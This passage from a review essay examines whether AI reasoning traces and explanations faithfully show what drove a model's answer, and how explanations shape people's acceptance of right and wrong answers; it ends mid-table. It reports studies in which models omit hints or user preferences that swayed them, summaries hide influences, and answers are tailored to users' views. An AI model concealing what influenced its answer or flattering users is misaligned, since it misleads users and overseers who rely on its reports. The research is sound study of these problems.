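With the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models tested, on all three sets of questions. So the text could change the answer, though a reader of it still wouldn't learn about the professor. The result doesn't show that the model was undecided when it began to write, because even an argument made up to justify D would make D more likely when attached to the question.

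Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer the same hinted question many times. In 16 attempts, Google's small Gemma 3 model mentioned the professor at least once on close to 90% of the questions. Most users see only one attempt, though, and the rate per attempt could be much lower. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its attempts at each question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The rates are also uncertain because the model used to detect mentions was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

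Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, correcting roughly a third of their wrong predictions in the best cases. Reasoning traces also helped. The experiment doesn't show whether people could use the explanations as well as the predicting models did.

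The displayed reasoning may add little to detecting a hidden influence on a model's answer. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for answers that a model had tailored to the user's preference. Given both the answer and the reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. The reasoning accounted for only 0.01 to 0.02 of that AUC when the preference was in the user's message, and it made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool.

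A trace is thus most informative about work that the model could do only by writing it out. It is much less informative about influences that can affect the answer without being written out, such as a user's opinion, so a trace that doesn't mention such an influence is poor evidence that there was none.

### What summaries and rewrites do to the link

When users see only a summary of the trace, they can miss an influence on the answer either because the trace omits it or because the summary does. R1's traces mentioned 39% of hints. If summaries kept a hypothetical 70% of those mentions, readers would learn of about 27% of the hints (39% × 70%). A summarizer given only the trace can't restore what the trace left out.

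The explanation in a model's final reply may leave out even more of what influenced the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a study of twelve reasoning models by Yüksel and colleagues, where the reasoning acknowledged 87.5% of influential signals but the replies acknowledged only 28.6%. The first figure is far higher than the rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, which again suggests that absolute rates depend on the test. But the gap between the two figures suggests that someone who reads only the reply will miss most of the influences acknowledged in the reasoning.

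Jeripity Venkata's experiment asked eight models factual questions and showed them a document with a false answer. The same model might accept or reject the document depending on its instructions. Explanations for these opposite answers scored 0.784 for similarity, nearly as high as the 0.817 for explanations of identical answers, while unrelated explanations scored 0.140. When asked about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice described him as a Japanese astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar. It then partly accepted the document's claim that he was a politician in one case and rejected it in the other. Explanations about the same man will naturally repeat facts about him, but those facts don't tell the reader why the answers differed.

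For the three models that returned their reasoning separately, the reasoning behind opposite answers differed more than the explanations in the replies did (0.709 compared with 0.787, p = 0.033), so the replies hid some of the difference. This result is based on only 23 pairs of answers and came mostly from Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Claude showed no gap. The "internal" reasoning from both Gemini and Claude was presumably already a summary. Researchers could directly measure what summarizing removes by running the hint test on an open model's raw traces and then on summaries of them.

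## Do users take the displayed reasoning for the real one?

A trace that leaves out what influenced the answer is most misleading to readers who take it for a record of how the model decided. Researchers know little about how many readers make this assumption. They have better evidence on whether people can tell which parts of a trace affected what the model wrote next.

### What people believe

Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then interviewed them about its responses. Nine thought the responses included a somewhat faithful account of how ChatGPT had reached its answers. Four of the nine thought so because of the step-by-step format common in answers to math questions, and two because of the sources. One of those two said a citation implies that the information came from that source. But participants usually had to ask for sources, so a citation could appear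 after the answer it seemed to explain.

Three participants firmly rejected the idea that ChatGPT's explanations show how it reached its answers. One said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". Another participant with the same view said its explanations describe "how a normal person would reach the answer". The paper says all three had high knowledge of language models, but its participant list puts one of them in the low-knowledge group. This may be a numbering error, since the paper then quotes a different person, who did have high knowledge.

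Kim and colleagues conclude that the belief was especially common among people who knew little about language models. But according to the same list, five of the eight people with low knowledge and four of the eight with high knowledge held it. Specialists make similar assumptions in their work. Barez and colleagues surveyed research papers and found that 14 of the 35 on medical AI relied on the chain of thought as an account of how the model worked.

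The ChatGPT users were judging ordinary replies from GPT-4o, which does not write a separate reasoning trace. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate "thinking" display on 234 people, who asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. For two of the three groups, a panel showed the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before the advice appeared. GPT-4o wrote this text after being instructed to describe the chatbot's values and intentions, stressing either emotional support or expertise. The instruction for the advice was the same in all three groups, so the panel did not show how the advice was produced.

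Some participants nevertheless took the displayed thinking for the chatbot's real reasoning. One wrote, "I appreciated seeing the chatbot's thought process in formulating the answer". Another said the panel confirmed that the information came from what the chatbot considered reliable sources, though this was only a claim in the panel's text. People who saw the expertise version rated the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 among those who saw no panel. One participant, however, noticed that the answer was less empathetic than the "thinking" had indicated it would be, and another said the sympathy "felt fake".

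Cox and colleagues did not count how many people believed the panel showed the model's real reasoning. Their question about how participants felt when the chatbot was "thinking" may also have encouraged participants to describe it that way. Palod and colleagues came closer to measuring this belief when they asked people whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes most often for the post-hoc explanations, which a different model had written. No survey or experiment appears to have directly measured, in a large sample, how many users think displayed reasoning records how the model decided.

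### Finding the sentence that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They used traces in which DeepSeek R1 and another open model, Qwen-3, solved 15 school arithmetic problems. They established the right answers by experiment:

1. They chose a target sentence in the trace.
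2. They deleted one earlier sentence and kept all the others.
3. They had the model write the target sentence again, with randomness switched off.
4. A language model rated how similar the new sentence was in meaning to the old one, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and 8 or more meant that it had not.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a reasoning trace up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would have begun without the influential sentence. The best scorers earned a bonus.

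Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The highest individual score was 48%. People who had a scientific background, had more experience of AI, or took longer did no better. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time (42% according to the paper's abstract).

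Accuracy was 37.8% for R1's traces and 20.9% for Qwen-3's. The second figure is worse than guessing, which suggests that some sentences in Qwen-3's traces looked influential when they weren't. But with only about 25 questions per model, the difference between the models may depend on which questions the researchers picked.

In one question from the test, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model started the next one with "So first, maybe I should find". A user might naturally choose an earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, but deleting it made no such difference, presumably because the problem itself gives the distance.

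A reader who chose the sentence about the sprints misidentified what prompted the model's next sentence, but did pick a fact that the solution needs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can't tell how one sentence in a trace leads to another, but weaker evidence that they misjudge what the final answer depends on. The researchers also had to exclude the sentence immediately before the target, which will often be the one the target most obviously follows from.

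### Turning points in right and wrong solutions

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step affected the final answer. They cut off a solution just before a step, had the model complete it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same with the step included:

importance = P(original answer, given the text including the step) − P(original answer, given the text before the step)

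The paper calls this quantity the step's "advantage", a term from reinforcement learning. A step counted as consequential if the researchers could be at least 95% sure it had changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup. This did not change the probability of its final answer, which was correct. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which led it to find a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look much alike, so a reader would have trouble telling which one affected the answer.

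A step can be necessary and still have an importance of zero. For example, a model adding up a bill will almost always write down the subtotal. The total depends on the subtotal, but writing it down doesn't change the probability of the final answer, because the model was going to write it anyway. The measure therefore identifies steps that change the probability of the final answer, not every step the answer depends on.

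No people judged the steps in this study. Du and colleagues asked language models to find the consequential ones, then trained several models specifically for the task. The main test used solutions by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode off. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential. The untrained judges did poorly. This is how often the trained judges were right about the 0.5% of steps that they ranked as most important:

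| | Solutions with a wrong answer | Solutions with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from the same collections as the training problems | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Problems from a different competition | 55–72% | 18–29% |

Even a perfect judge would score well below 100%, because 50 completions give only a rough estimate of each probability. The researchers estimated this limit at roughly 56 to 72%, so the trained judges did about as well as possible on their top picks in wrong solutions, but less well when they had to pick out more steps.

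Du and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between wrong and right solutions. First, the consequential step in wrong solutions was often the one that stated the final answer, which suggests that the model had made up an answer at the end instead of working towards it. A judge can find that step by looking for the final answer. Second, an obvious mistake may be easier to recognise than the idea that leads to a correct solution.

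If the first explanation is correct, the result is less useful to readers, because finding the sentence that states an answer doesn't show them that the answer is wrong. Readers also don't know in advance whether a solution is right or wrong. If trained models miss most of the turning points in right solutions, untrained people probably will too, although someone who knows more mathematics than these models might notice things the models miss.

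Du and colleagues found that solutions to easier problems were less likely to contain a consequential step, and their easier problems included the collection that Levy and colleagues used. Participants in the Levy experiment may therefore have been looking for influences in texts that had little effect on the final answer.

### The dispute over the word "thinking"

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers and companies should stop calling the text a model produces before its answer "thinking" or "reasoning". They prefer "intermediate tokens" and accept that producing them helps the model. But they object to the idea that readers can use these tokens to understand how the model reached its answer or to decide whether to trust that answer.

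Part of their case rests on how reasoning models are trained. Developers typically reward a model for a correct final answer without checking that the text before it is correct. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first version of R1, mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and the company used additional training to make them readable. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the additional training made the model less accurate, with no measured improvement in whether the traces were valid.

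Their main evidence comes from small models they trained on mazes, each paired with a record of how A*, a standard search method, had found a path through it. Software can check every line of such a record, which is hard to do for a trace in English. The models often produced a correct path after an invalid record. The researchers then trained other models on mazes paired with records from different mazes, and these models found paths as well as the first ones or better. Accuracy dropped only when the training mixed correct and swapped records. The researchers conclude that a consistent pattern in the text may matter more than its meaning.

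The length of a trace can mislead readers too. One model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces even when there were no walls between the start and the goal, and still failed to find the path. A reader who took length as a sign of effort would have thought the problem was hard.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, argues that it is unwise to rely on these texts to monitor a model in safety-critical settings without better evidence that they correspond to its internal computations.

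The maze experiments show that a model can benefit from text with the wrong meaning, but not that a model trained on ordinary language is unaffected by what its text means. In the geometry problem that Du and colleagues describe, the model became much more likely to reach the right answer after it questioned the coordinates that were wrong, so the content of the text seems to have mattered.

Kambhampati and colleagues also dismiss the "aha" in R1's traces, arguing that the model, unlike a person, has no internal state that could suddenly change. But Boppana and colleagues present evidence that such moments are more common when the model's internal activity does not point to the same answer throughout, which gives some reason to doubt this argument.

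People who call a model's trace "thinking" or "reasoning" don't necessarily claim that models think as humans do. Cox and colleagues use both words but state that neither implies human-like logic. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats unfaithful traces as a problem to work on, not a reason to stop using traces. Researchers who present a trace as evidence of how a model decided should test whether it is, for instance by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, consider it promising that reasoning models acknowledge hints much more often than other models. If training can make traces more faithful, the word "reasoning" may become more accurate.

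The two sides disagree less than their dispute over terminology suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may correspond to reasoning, but say the match may be accidental and users can't rely on it. Barez and colleagues also want independent checks, but would keep using chains of thought.

These arguments can't settle whether the word itself misleads users, which is an empirical question. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Göldi and others in which a brain icon, together with statements such as "I believe that the user stated", made people feel more strongly that a chatbot had behaved as they expected. Because the study changed the icon and the statements together, it can't separate their effects. A direct test would be to show people the same text under the headings "Thinking" and "Intermediate text" and compare which answers they accept.

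### Does the belief lead people to accept wrong answers?

Kambhampati and colleagues say that showing a trace or summary with a wrong answer makes users more likely to accept it. They cite the experiment by Palod and colleagues, which shares three authors with their paper. As described earlier, the experiment's published figures don't support the claim. The experiment also didn't vary what people believed about the text.

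Users who believe that a trace records a careful process may see less need to check the answer. But people can also accept an answer because the argument for it convinces them, regardless of how the model produced it. The belief should matter more when users can't check the argument and have to judge the process instead, as with medical advice or an obscure fact.

Believing that the displayed reasoning is the real reasoning could also protect users. A reader who takes "I'm not sure" in a trace for real doubt has a reason to be careful, while one who thinks the trace is a performance may ignore the phrase. The belief might therefore lead users to accept more wrong answers when the trace sounds confident and fewer when it sounds hesitant.

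The closest experiment changed people's general ideas about language models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025, not the team behind the hiring experiment) showed people a roughly five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. In their second study, 604 people also answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional assistant from Kim and colleagues' earlier experiment. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the explanations, for right and wrong answers alike, contained a contradiction.

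The companion video made people attribute more mental capacities to language models, such as having intentions or remembering things. It did not significantly change how often they agreed with Theta. Agreement was 76.6% after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% without a video.

The machine video, which explained how models generate text, made people's agreement depend more on whether an explanation was consistent. Across all groups, people agreed with 85.2% of the answers with consistent explanations and 62.3% of those with contradictory ones. Among people who watched the machine video, the figures were 87.3% and 57.1%, a significantly larger drop. In the first study, this video did not change which mental capacities people attributed to the models. The video that did change those beliefs did not affect reliance, so the machine video seems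 to have worked in some other way, perhaps by making people read more carefully.

Contradictions were equally common in explanations of right and wrong answers, so being more sensitive to them did not necessarily help people reject the wrong ones. The main analysis also did not test whether the videos' effect differed between right and wrong answers.

No experiment appears to have manipulated the belief that displayed reasoning shows how the model decided. One could do so without deceiving anyone, because research supports messages in both directions. All participants would see the same answers and traces, half of them for wrong answers, after reading one of three short texts:

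- One group would read about experiments in which the text a model wrote changed its answer.
- Another would read about experiments in which the text left out what had influenced the answer.
- A third would read only that language models make mistakes, to separate the effect of the belief from that of a general warning.

Afterwards, participants would say how closely they thought the traces matched the way the model had decided. The experiment could show how this belief affects acceptance only if the messages changed it. In that case, the researchers could compare the shares of right and wrong answers that each group accepted. If the belief simply makes people more trusting, it should raise both shares. The materials should include arguments that readers can and can't check, and both confident and hesitant traces, since the effect may differ between them.

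The experiment would not have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance of wrong answers from 55% to 65%, it would need about 370 independent judgements of wrong answers per group. But judgements by the same person tend to be alike. If each participant judged eight wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.2 between those judgements, each group would need about 112 people. It would need more if the effect varied a lot between questions.

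## When do explanations help more than they harm?

An explanation can make people accept both more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether it helps them overall then depends on how often the model is right.

### The break-even point

Suppose an explanation adds a percentage points to people's accuracy when the model is right and costs them b points when it is wrong. If p is the model's own accuracy, the overall effect is:

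change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

The explanation helps on balance when p is above the break-even point, b / (a + b). This assumes all mistakes are equally serious. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the break-even point becomes k × b / (a + k × b).

The experiments by Si and colleagues and Kim and colleagues give these values:

| Comparison | a | b | Break-even point | Break-even point if k is 5 |
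|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues: ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, compared with no help | 26 | 14 | 35% | 73% |
| Kim and colleagues: explained answer, compared with a bare answer | 11.0 | 4.6 | 29% | 68% |
| Kim and colleagues: the same, with links to sources in both versions | 6.5 | 8.7 | 57% | 87% |

The 35% threshold applies to ChatGPT's verdict and reasons together, not to the reasons alone. Above that accuracy, people did better with ChatGPT than on their own. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, and at that accuracy the formula gives a gain of about 17 points, close to the 15 points that Si and colleagues measured. People would have been better off without ChatGPT only if accepting a wrong verdict did more than about 6.6 times as much damage as rejecting a right one.

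All these break-even points are rough. The variation in participants' results suggests that the true value for Si and colleagues could be anywhere from about 8% to 62%. For the responses without links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, it could be anywhere from zero to about 60%, even if the judgements were independent.

Older research on automated aids suggests a higher threshold. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites work by Wickens and Dixon in which an aid that was right less than about 70 to 75% of the time could leave people worse off than no aid. Si and colleagues made a similar comparison, but the thresholds differ, so a break-even point from one task is a poor guide to another.

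Sometimes the benefits and harms of explanations cancel out. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment with an AI that was right two thirds of the time. When its recommendations came with a predicted outcome, people followed 83.8% of the right ones, compared with 81.6% across all three conditions. But they overrode 29.1% of the wrong ones, compared with 35.1% across all three. Their accuracy was between 65.5% and 66.9% in every condition.

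Even when a model's accuracy is above the break-even point, its explanations may not improve people's judgement. An explanation that raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally breaks even when the model is right 50% of the time, so it looks helpful with any model that is usually right. People would gain even more by accepting every answer from such a model. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people with ChatGPT's help were right 74% of the time, slightly less often than ChatGPT itself.

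### Do people behave the same way with a better model?

The formula assumes that a and b stay the same whatever the model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues fixed their assistant's accuracy at 50% and left for future work the question of whether explanations have a different effect when the model is more accurate.

There is good evidence that people respond to a system's accuracy. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) measured how often people changed their predictions to match a model's. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust. However, people may not adjust enough. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, they depend more on an automated system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement would justify.

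The more people depend on a system, the harder it is for them to catch its remaining errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies in which people monitored highly reliable systems less carefully, particularly if the system did not explain its behaviour. In another study it cites, people noticed more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

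These findings concern reliance in general, but the break-even point depends on what the explanation adds. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* comes closer to measuring this, because it varied both the system's reliability and the transparency of its advice. People accepted 94% of right advice with high transparency and 88% with medium transparency. The benefit was larger when the system was less reliable, so *a* was not constant. A value of *a* measured with a model that is right half the time may therefore be too high for a better model.

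The results for wrong advice are less clear. Neither transparency nor reliability had a significant overall effect on how often people rejected it. When transparency was high, people rejected wrong advice less often if it came from the more reliable system (p = 0.02), but that p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04.

Complacent users might accept nearly every answer with or without an explanation, which would shrink both a and b. If both shrank by the same proportion, the break-even point would not change and the explanation would matter less. But a better model probably makes its remaining mistakes on harder questions, where readers are less able to notice a bad argument, so b could grow as the model improves.

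### Answers that are cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. The goal is "complementary performance", meaning a person and an AI together do better than either could alone. Simply agreeing with the AI more often can't achieve this, because it can at best match the AI's accuracy.

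In the paper's main example, an AI says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI highlights the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. The person can then reject bad paths and only has to solve the mazes where the AI failed, so the two can do better together even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

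Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take an exponentially long search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once.

Even in the maze example, a highlighted path can prove that a solution exists but not that none does. If the path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another may still exist. And if the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to the AI's chosen exit does little to confirm the answer. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit, because they could then compare the paths.

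Readers can check a step in a proof for themselves, as they can with the maze path. Anyone who reads that 21 × 51 = 1071 can do the multiplication. A factual claim from a model's memory can't be checked this way. Fok and Weld use the question of where Albert Einstein was born. A passage from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to confirm the answer, but if a language model writes the same passage from memory, the reader has only the model's output to support both the answer and the evidence.

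Fok and Weld argue that whether an explanation is faithful doesn't matter for a single decision. A correct proof that 21 divides two numbers is just as useful if the model took 21 from a remark by the user. An accurate list of the millions of numbers inside a model would be faithful, but nobody could use it. They accept that faithful explanations can help people learn over time what an AI is good at.

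People also need to know enough to do the checking. That may be why, in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces seemed to help people who thought they might be able to solve a problem.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation did not help people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, the person and AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In the other three they did, but it was unclear whether the explanation was the reason, since people did equally well when shown just the AI's answer and confidence score. In the remaining five results, the explanation enabled verification, and the person and AI together outperformed either one alone.

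The match is impressive, but it isn't independent evidence, because Fok and Weld were classifying published results, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgement. People also miss errors when they can check the answer. In the experiment by González and colleagues, one of the five successes, participants still accepted nearly a third of the wrong answers when they were shown a Wikipedia passage.

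Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. Accepting the AI's answer is sensible, but it counts as overreliance under that definition whenever the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would instead judge people by whether they rely on the AI when they can expect it to do better than them. This judges a user's strategy more fairly, but outcomes still matter to anyone deciding whether to show an explanation.

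### The price of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice. People weigh effort against benefits when deciding whether to solve the task themselves, check the AI's answer or just accept it.

In a simplified calculation, if a right answer is worth V and the AI is wrong a share 1 − p of the time, checking is worth at most (1 − p) × V on average. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a person who earns 50 cents per right answer gains at most 10 cents per check, and someone who earns one cent gains at most a fifth of a cent. If the AI is wrong only one time in a hundred, checking even the 50-cent answer gains at most half a cent. A rational user would therefore check less as models improve, which is another reason to doubt that a and b stay constant.

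Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

The first study compared showing people only the AI's answer with also highlighting a path through the maze. The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but not in the smallest ones, which people could easily solve themselves. The result for medium mazes suggested a reduction but was too uncertain to confirm one. In an exploratory analysis, the path also raised people's overall accuracy in the largest mazes.

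In the second study, some participants saw the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted path, in both medium and large mazes, and their overreliance did not differ from that of people who saw no explanation. Both forms contained the same information, but readers of the list had to trace the steps through the maze themselves.

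The researchers then made the errors as obvious as possible by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw this version. In the fourth study, 114 people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* also reports that people relied on an AI less and overrode it more often when they were paid for accuracy. In the fifth study, people valued explanations more when they were easier to read and when the mazes were harder.

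The maze experiments support the idea that people check more when checking is easy or errors have serious consequences. But the researchers gave every wrong explanation a visible flaw. A language model can support a wrong answer with an invented fact that is consistent with the rest of the text. Readers then have to consult another source to catch the error, however clear the writing is.

### Picture puzzles and law-school questions

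*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the source of the encouraging LSAT results described earlier, reports a larger set of experiments comparing explanations on a visual task and a verbal one. It is a revised version of a paper first released as *The Persuasion Paradox*. Participants in all three experiments were students with a science or engineering background, and they earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

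The visual task used RAVEN puzzles, which show a 3 × 3 grid of shapes with one missing and ask which of eight options completes it. In the first experiment, 27 people gave an answer, saw the AI's choice, and then saw either a written explanation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from a specialised image program. They could revise their answer each time:

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
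| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate only from seeing the AI's answer and more confident only from seeing the explanation, which is the "paradox" in the original title.

The revised paper breaks down the 206 cases in which people had initially disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong, the share of people's answers that were correct was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, the share fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference of three answers out of 108. Explanations therefore had almost no effect on decisions in either direction, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. People's initial confidence mattered much more. They switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident and 35.9%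 when they had been most confident.

In the second experiment, 100 people solved ten puzzles each. One group worked without AI and was right 24.6% of the time. The other four groups saw an AI answer that was right for six of the ten puzzles. Accuracy was 53.5% for the group that saw only the answer, 55.0% for the group that also saw a heat map, 57.0% for the group that also saw Claude's explanation, and 60.5% for the group that also saw the probability that the image program assigned to each option.

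Cohen and colleagues also measured recovery, the share of the AI's mistakes for which people gave the right answer instead. Recovery was 16.2% with Claude's explanation and 37.5% with probabilities. But people accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers with the explanation and 75.8% with probabilities. By the break-even formula, these figures mean the explanation is better than probabilities only if the AI is right more than about 72% of the time.

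### How the revision changed the result

The first version concluded that explanations made people much less able to recover from the AI's mistakes. It reported a significant difference in recovery between the groups (test statistic 50.55, p < 0.001), but it reported the same statistic for overall accuracy. The test also covered six groups, including the people who saw no AI answer and so had no AI mistake to recover from. The researchers had probably copied the accuracy result by accident.

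The revised paper compares recovery among only the four groups that had help from the AI. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (test statistic = 7.59, p = 0.055), and the paper presents the advantage of probabilities as descriptive only.

Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the groups solved different sets of puzzles. The researchers chose ten for each group so that the AI would be right on six. The answers came from Claude for the group that read explanations, and from the image program for the groups that saw heat maps or probabilities. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to spot than the image program's.

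The sixth "group" was a rule for combining people's answers with the AI's. It used the image program's answer when the program's top choice was more than 10 percentage points more probable than its second choice, and the person's answer otherwise. The rule reached 69.5% accuracy, higher than any group of participants. Because it reused the answers of the 20 people who had seen probabilities, the revision no longer treats it as a separate group and uses it as a benchmark instead.

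### Why the LSAT explanations worked

In the third experiment, 80 people answered ten LSAT questions each. ChatGPT, running on GPT-5, was right on six of them. Corrected answers are those for which people rejected the AI's mistake and chose the right option:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
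| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanation has no break-even point because it helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Most explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, but probabilities made them reject more, whether the answers were right or wrong. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the AI was right and rose by 7.5 points when it was wrong, so showing probabilities would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than half the time. The probabilities were a poor warning of errors because GPT-5 often assigned very high ones to its wrong answers.

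The evidence that recovery improved is weaker than it appears in the table. Here too, the paper gives the same test statistic, 22.30, for recovery and accuracy, and the revision did not correct this. Each percentage is based on only 80 judgements. If we treat those judgements as independent, the difference between 27.5% and 47.5% is roughly 2.7 standard errors.

In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw the language model's explanation did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Every group had AI help, so we can't tell whether they also did better than they would have alone. Expert explanations helped much less. These were LSAT explanations that Bansal and colleagues had used, and Fok and Weld had classified them as not letting people verify the answer.

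One possibly important difference is that the researchers told GPT-5 to comment on every answer option in one or two sentences, and showed participants its text unedited. Readers could compare the case for the chosen option with what the model wrote about the others, much as they could compare the paths to all three exits of a maze. Nobody tested separately whether this comparison helped, and GPT-5's text may have been better in other ways.

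The visual puzzles resemble the mazes with written directions because readers had to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions. Cohen and colleagues think this may explain the difference between the tasks, but the experiments can't isolate the cause because they also used different models and explanations.

The ratings also fit poorly with the first version's claim that trust and perceived clarity are bad predictors of performance. Of the displays participants rated, probabilities got the highest scores for understanding, clarity and trust on the puzzles, and the language model's explanation got the highest on the LSAT. In each task, people were most accurate with the display that had the best ratings.

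## What helps users reject wrong answers and still accept right ones?

A remedy that only makes people distrust the model will stop them from accepting right answers as well as wrong ones. When one display helps users accept right answers and another helps them reject wrong ones, the break-even formula gives the model accuracy above which the first works better overall.

### Arguing both sides

Si and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance by showing sixteen people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side, without an overall verdict.

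When ChatGPT's ordinary one-sided explanation was wrong about a claim, people judged the claim correctly 35% of the time with that explanation and 56% of the time with a two-sided one. When the one-sided explanation was right, they were correct 87% of the time with it and 73% of the time with the two-sided one. Both differences were significant. The two-sided explanation therefore leads to higher overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time (21 / (21 + 14)). ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, and at that rate people would be about 6 points more accurate with the one-sided explanation.

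The 60% figure is rough because each group had only 16 people, and the true value could be between about 25% and 85%. However, the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues found for one-sided and two-sided explanations give a similar threshold of 64%.

The most common reason readers gave for choosing a side was that its argument seemed stronger (41.8% of reasons). One wrote that "the refutation seems more logically sound", and another felt that the supporting argument was trying too hard. In other cases, both arguments led to the same conclusion, as described earlier.

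Comparing arguments works well when one of them is visibly bad. For example, readers need no knowledge of astronomy to reject ChatGPT's argument against the true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT treated proposals for future missions as evidence of a second visit, and said that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13.

Another claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. He ranks fifth. ChatGPT wrote an argument for the claim that put him third and one against it that put him fifth, and both cited Wikipedia. Neither argument shows which number is right, and some readers chose the wrong one.

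### Reading the source material

Si and colleagues gave another group the ten Wikipedia passages that ChatGPT had used, without any text by ChatGPT. The passages averaged 188 words, so each claim came with nearly 1,900 words to read. A further group saw both the passages and the one-sided explanation.

The table shows accuracy for all five groups. It also gives d' and c, calculated from how often people reached the same conclusion as ChatGPT's one-sided explanation, whether or not they had seen it.

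| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
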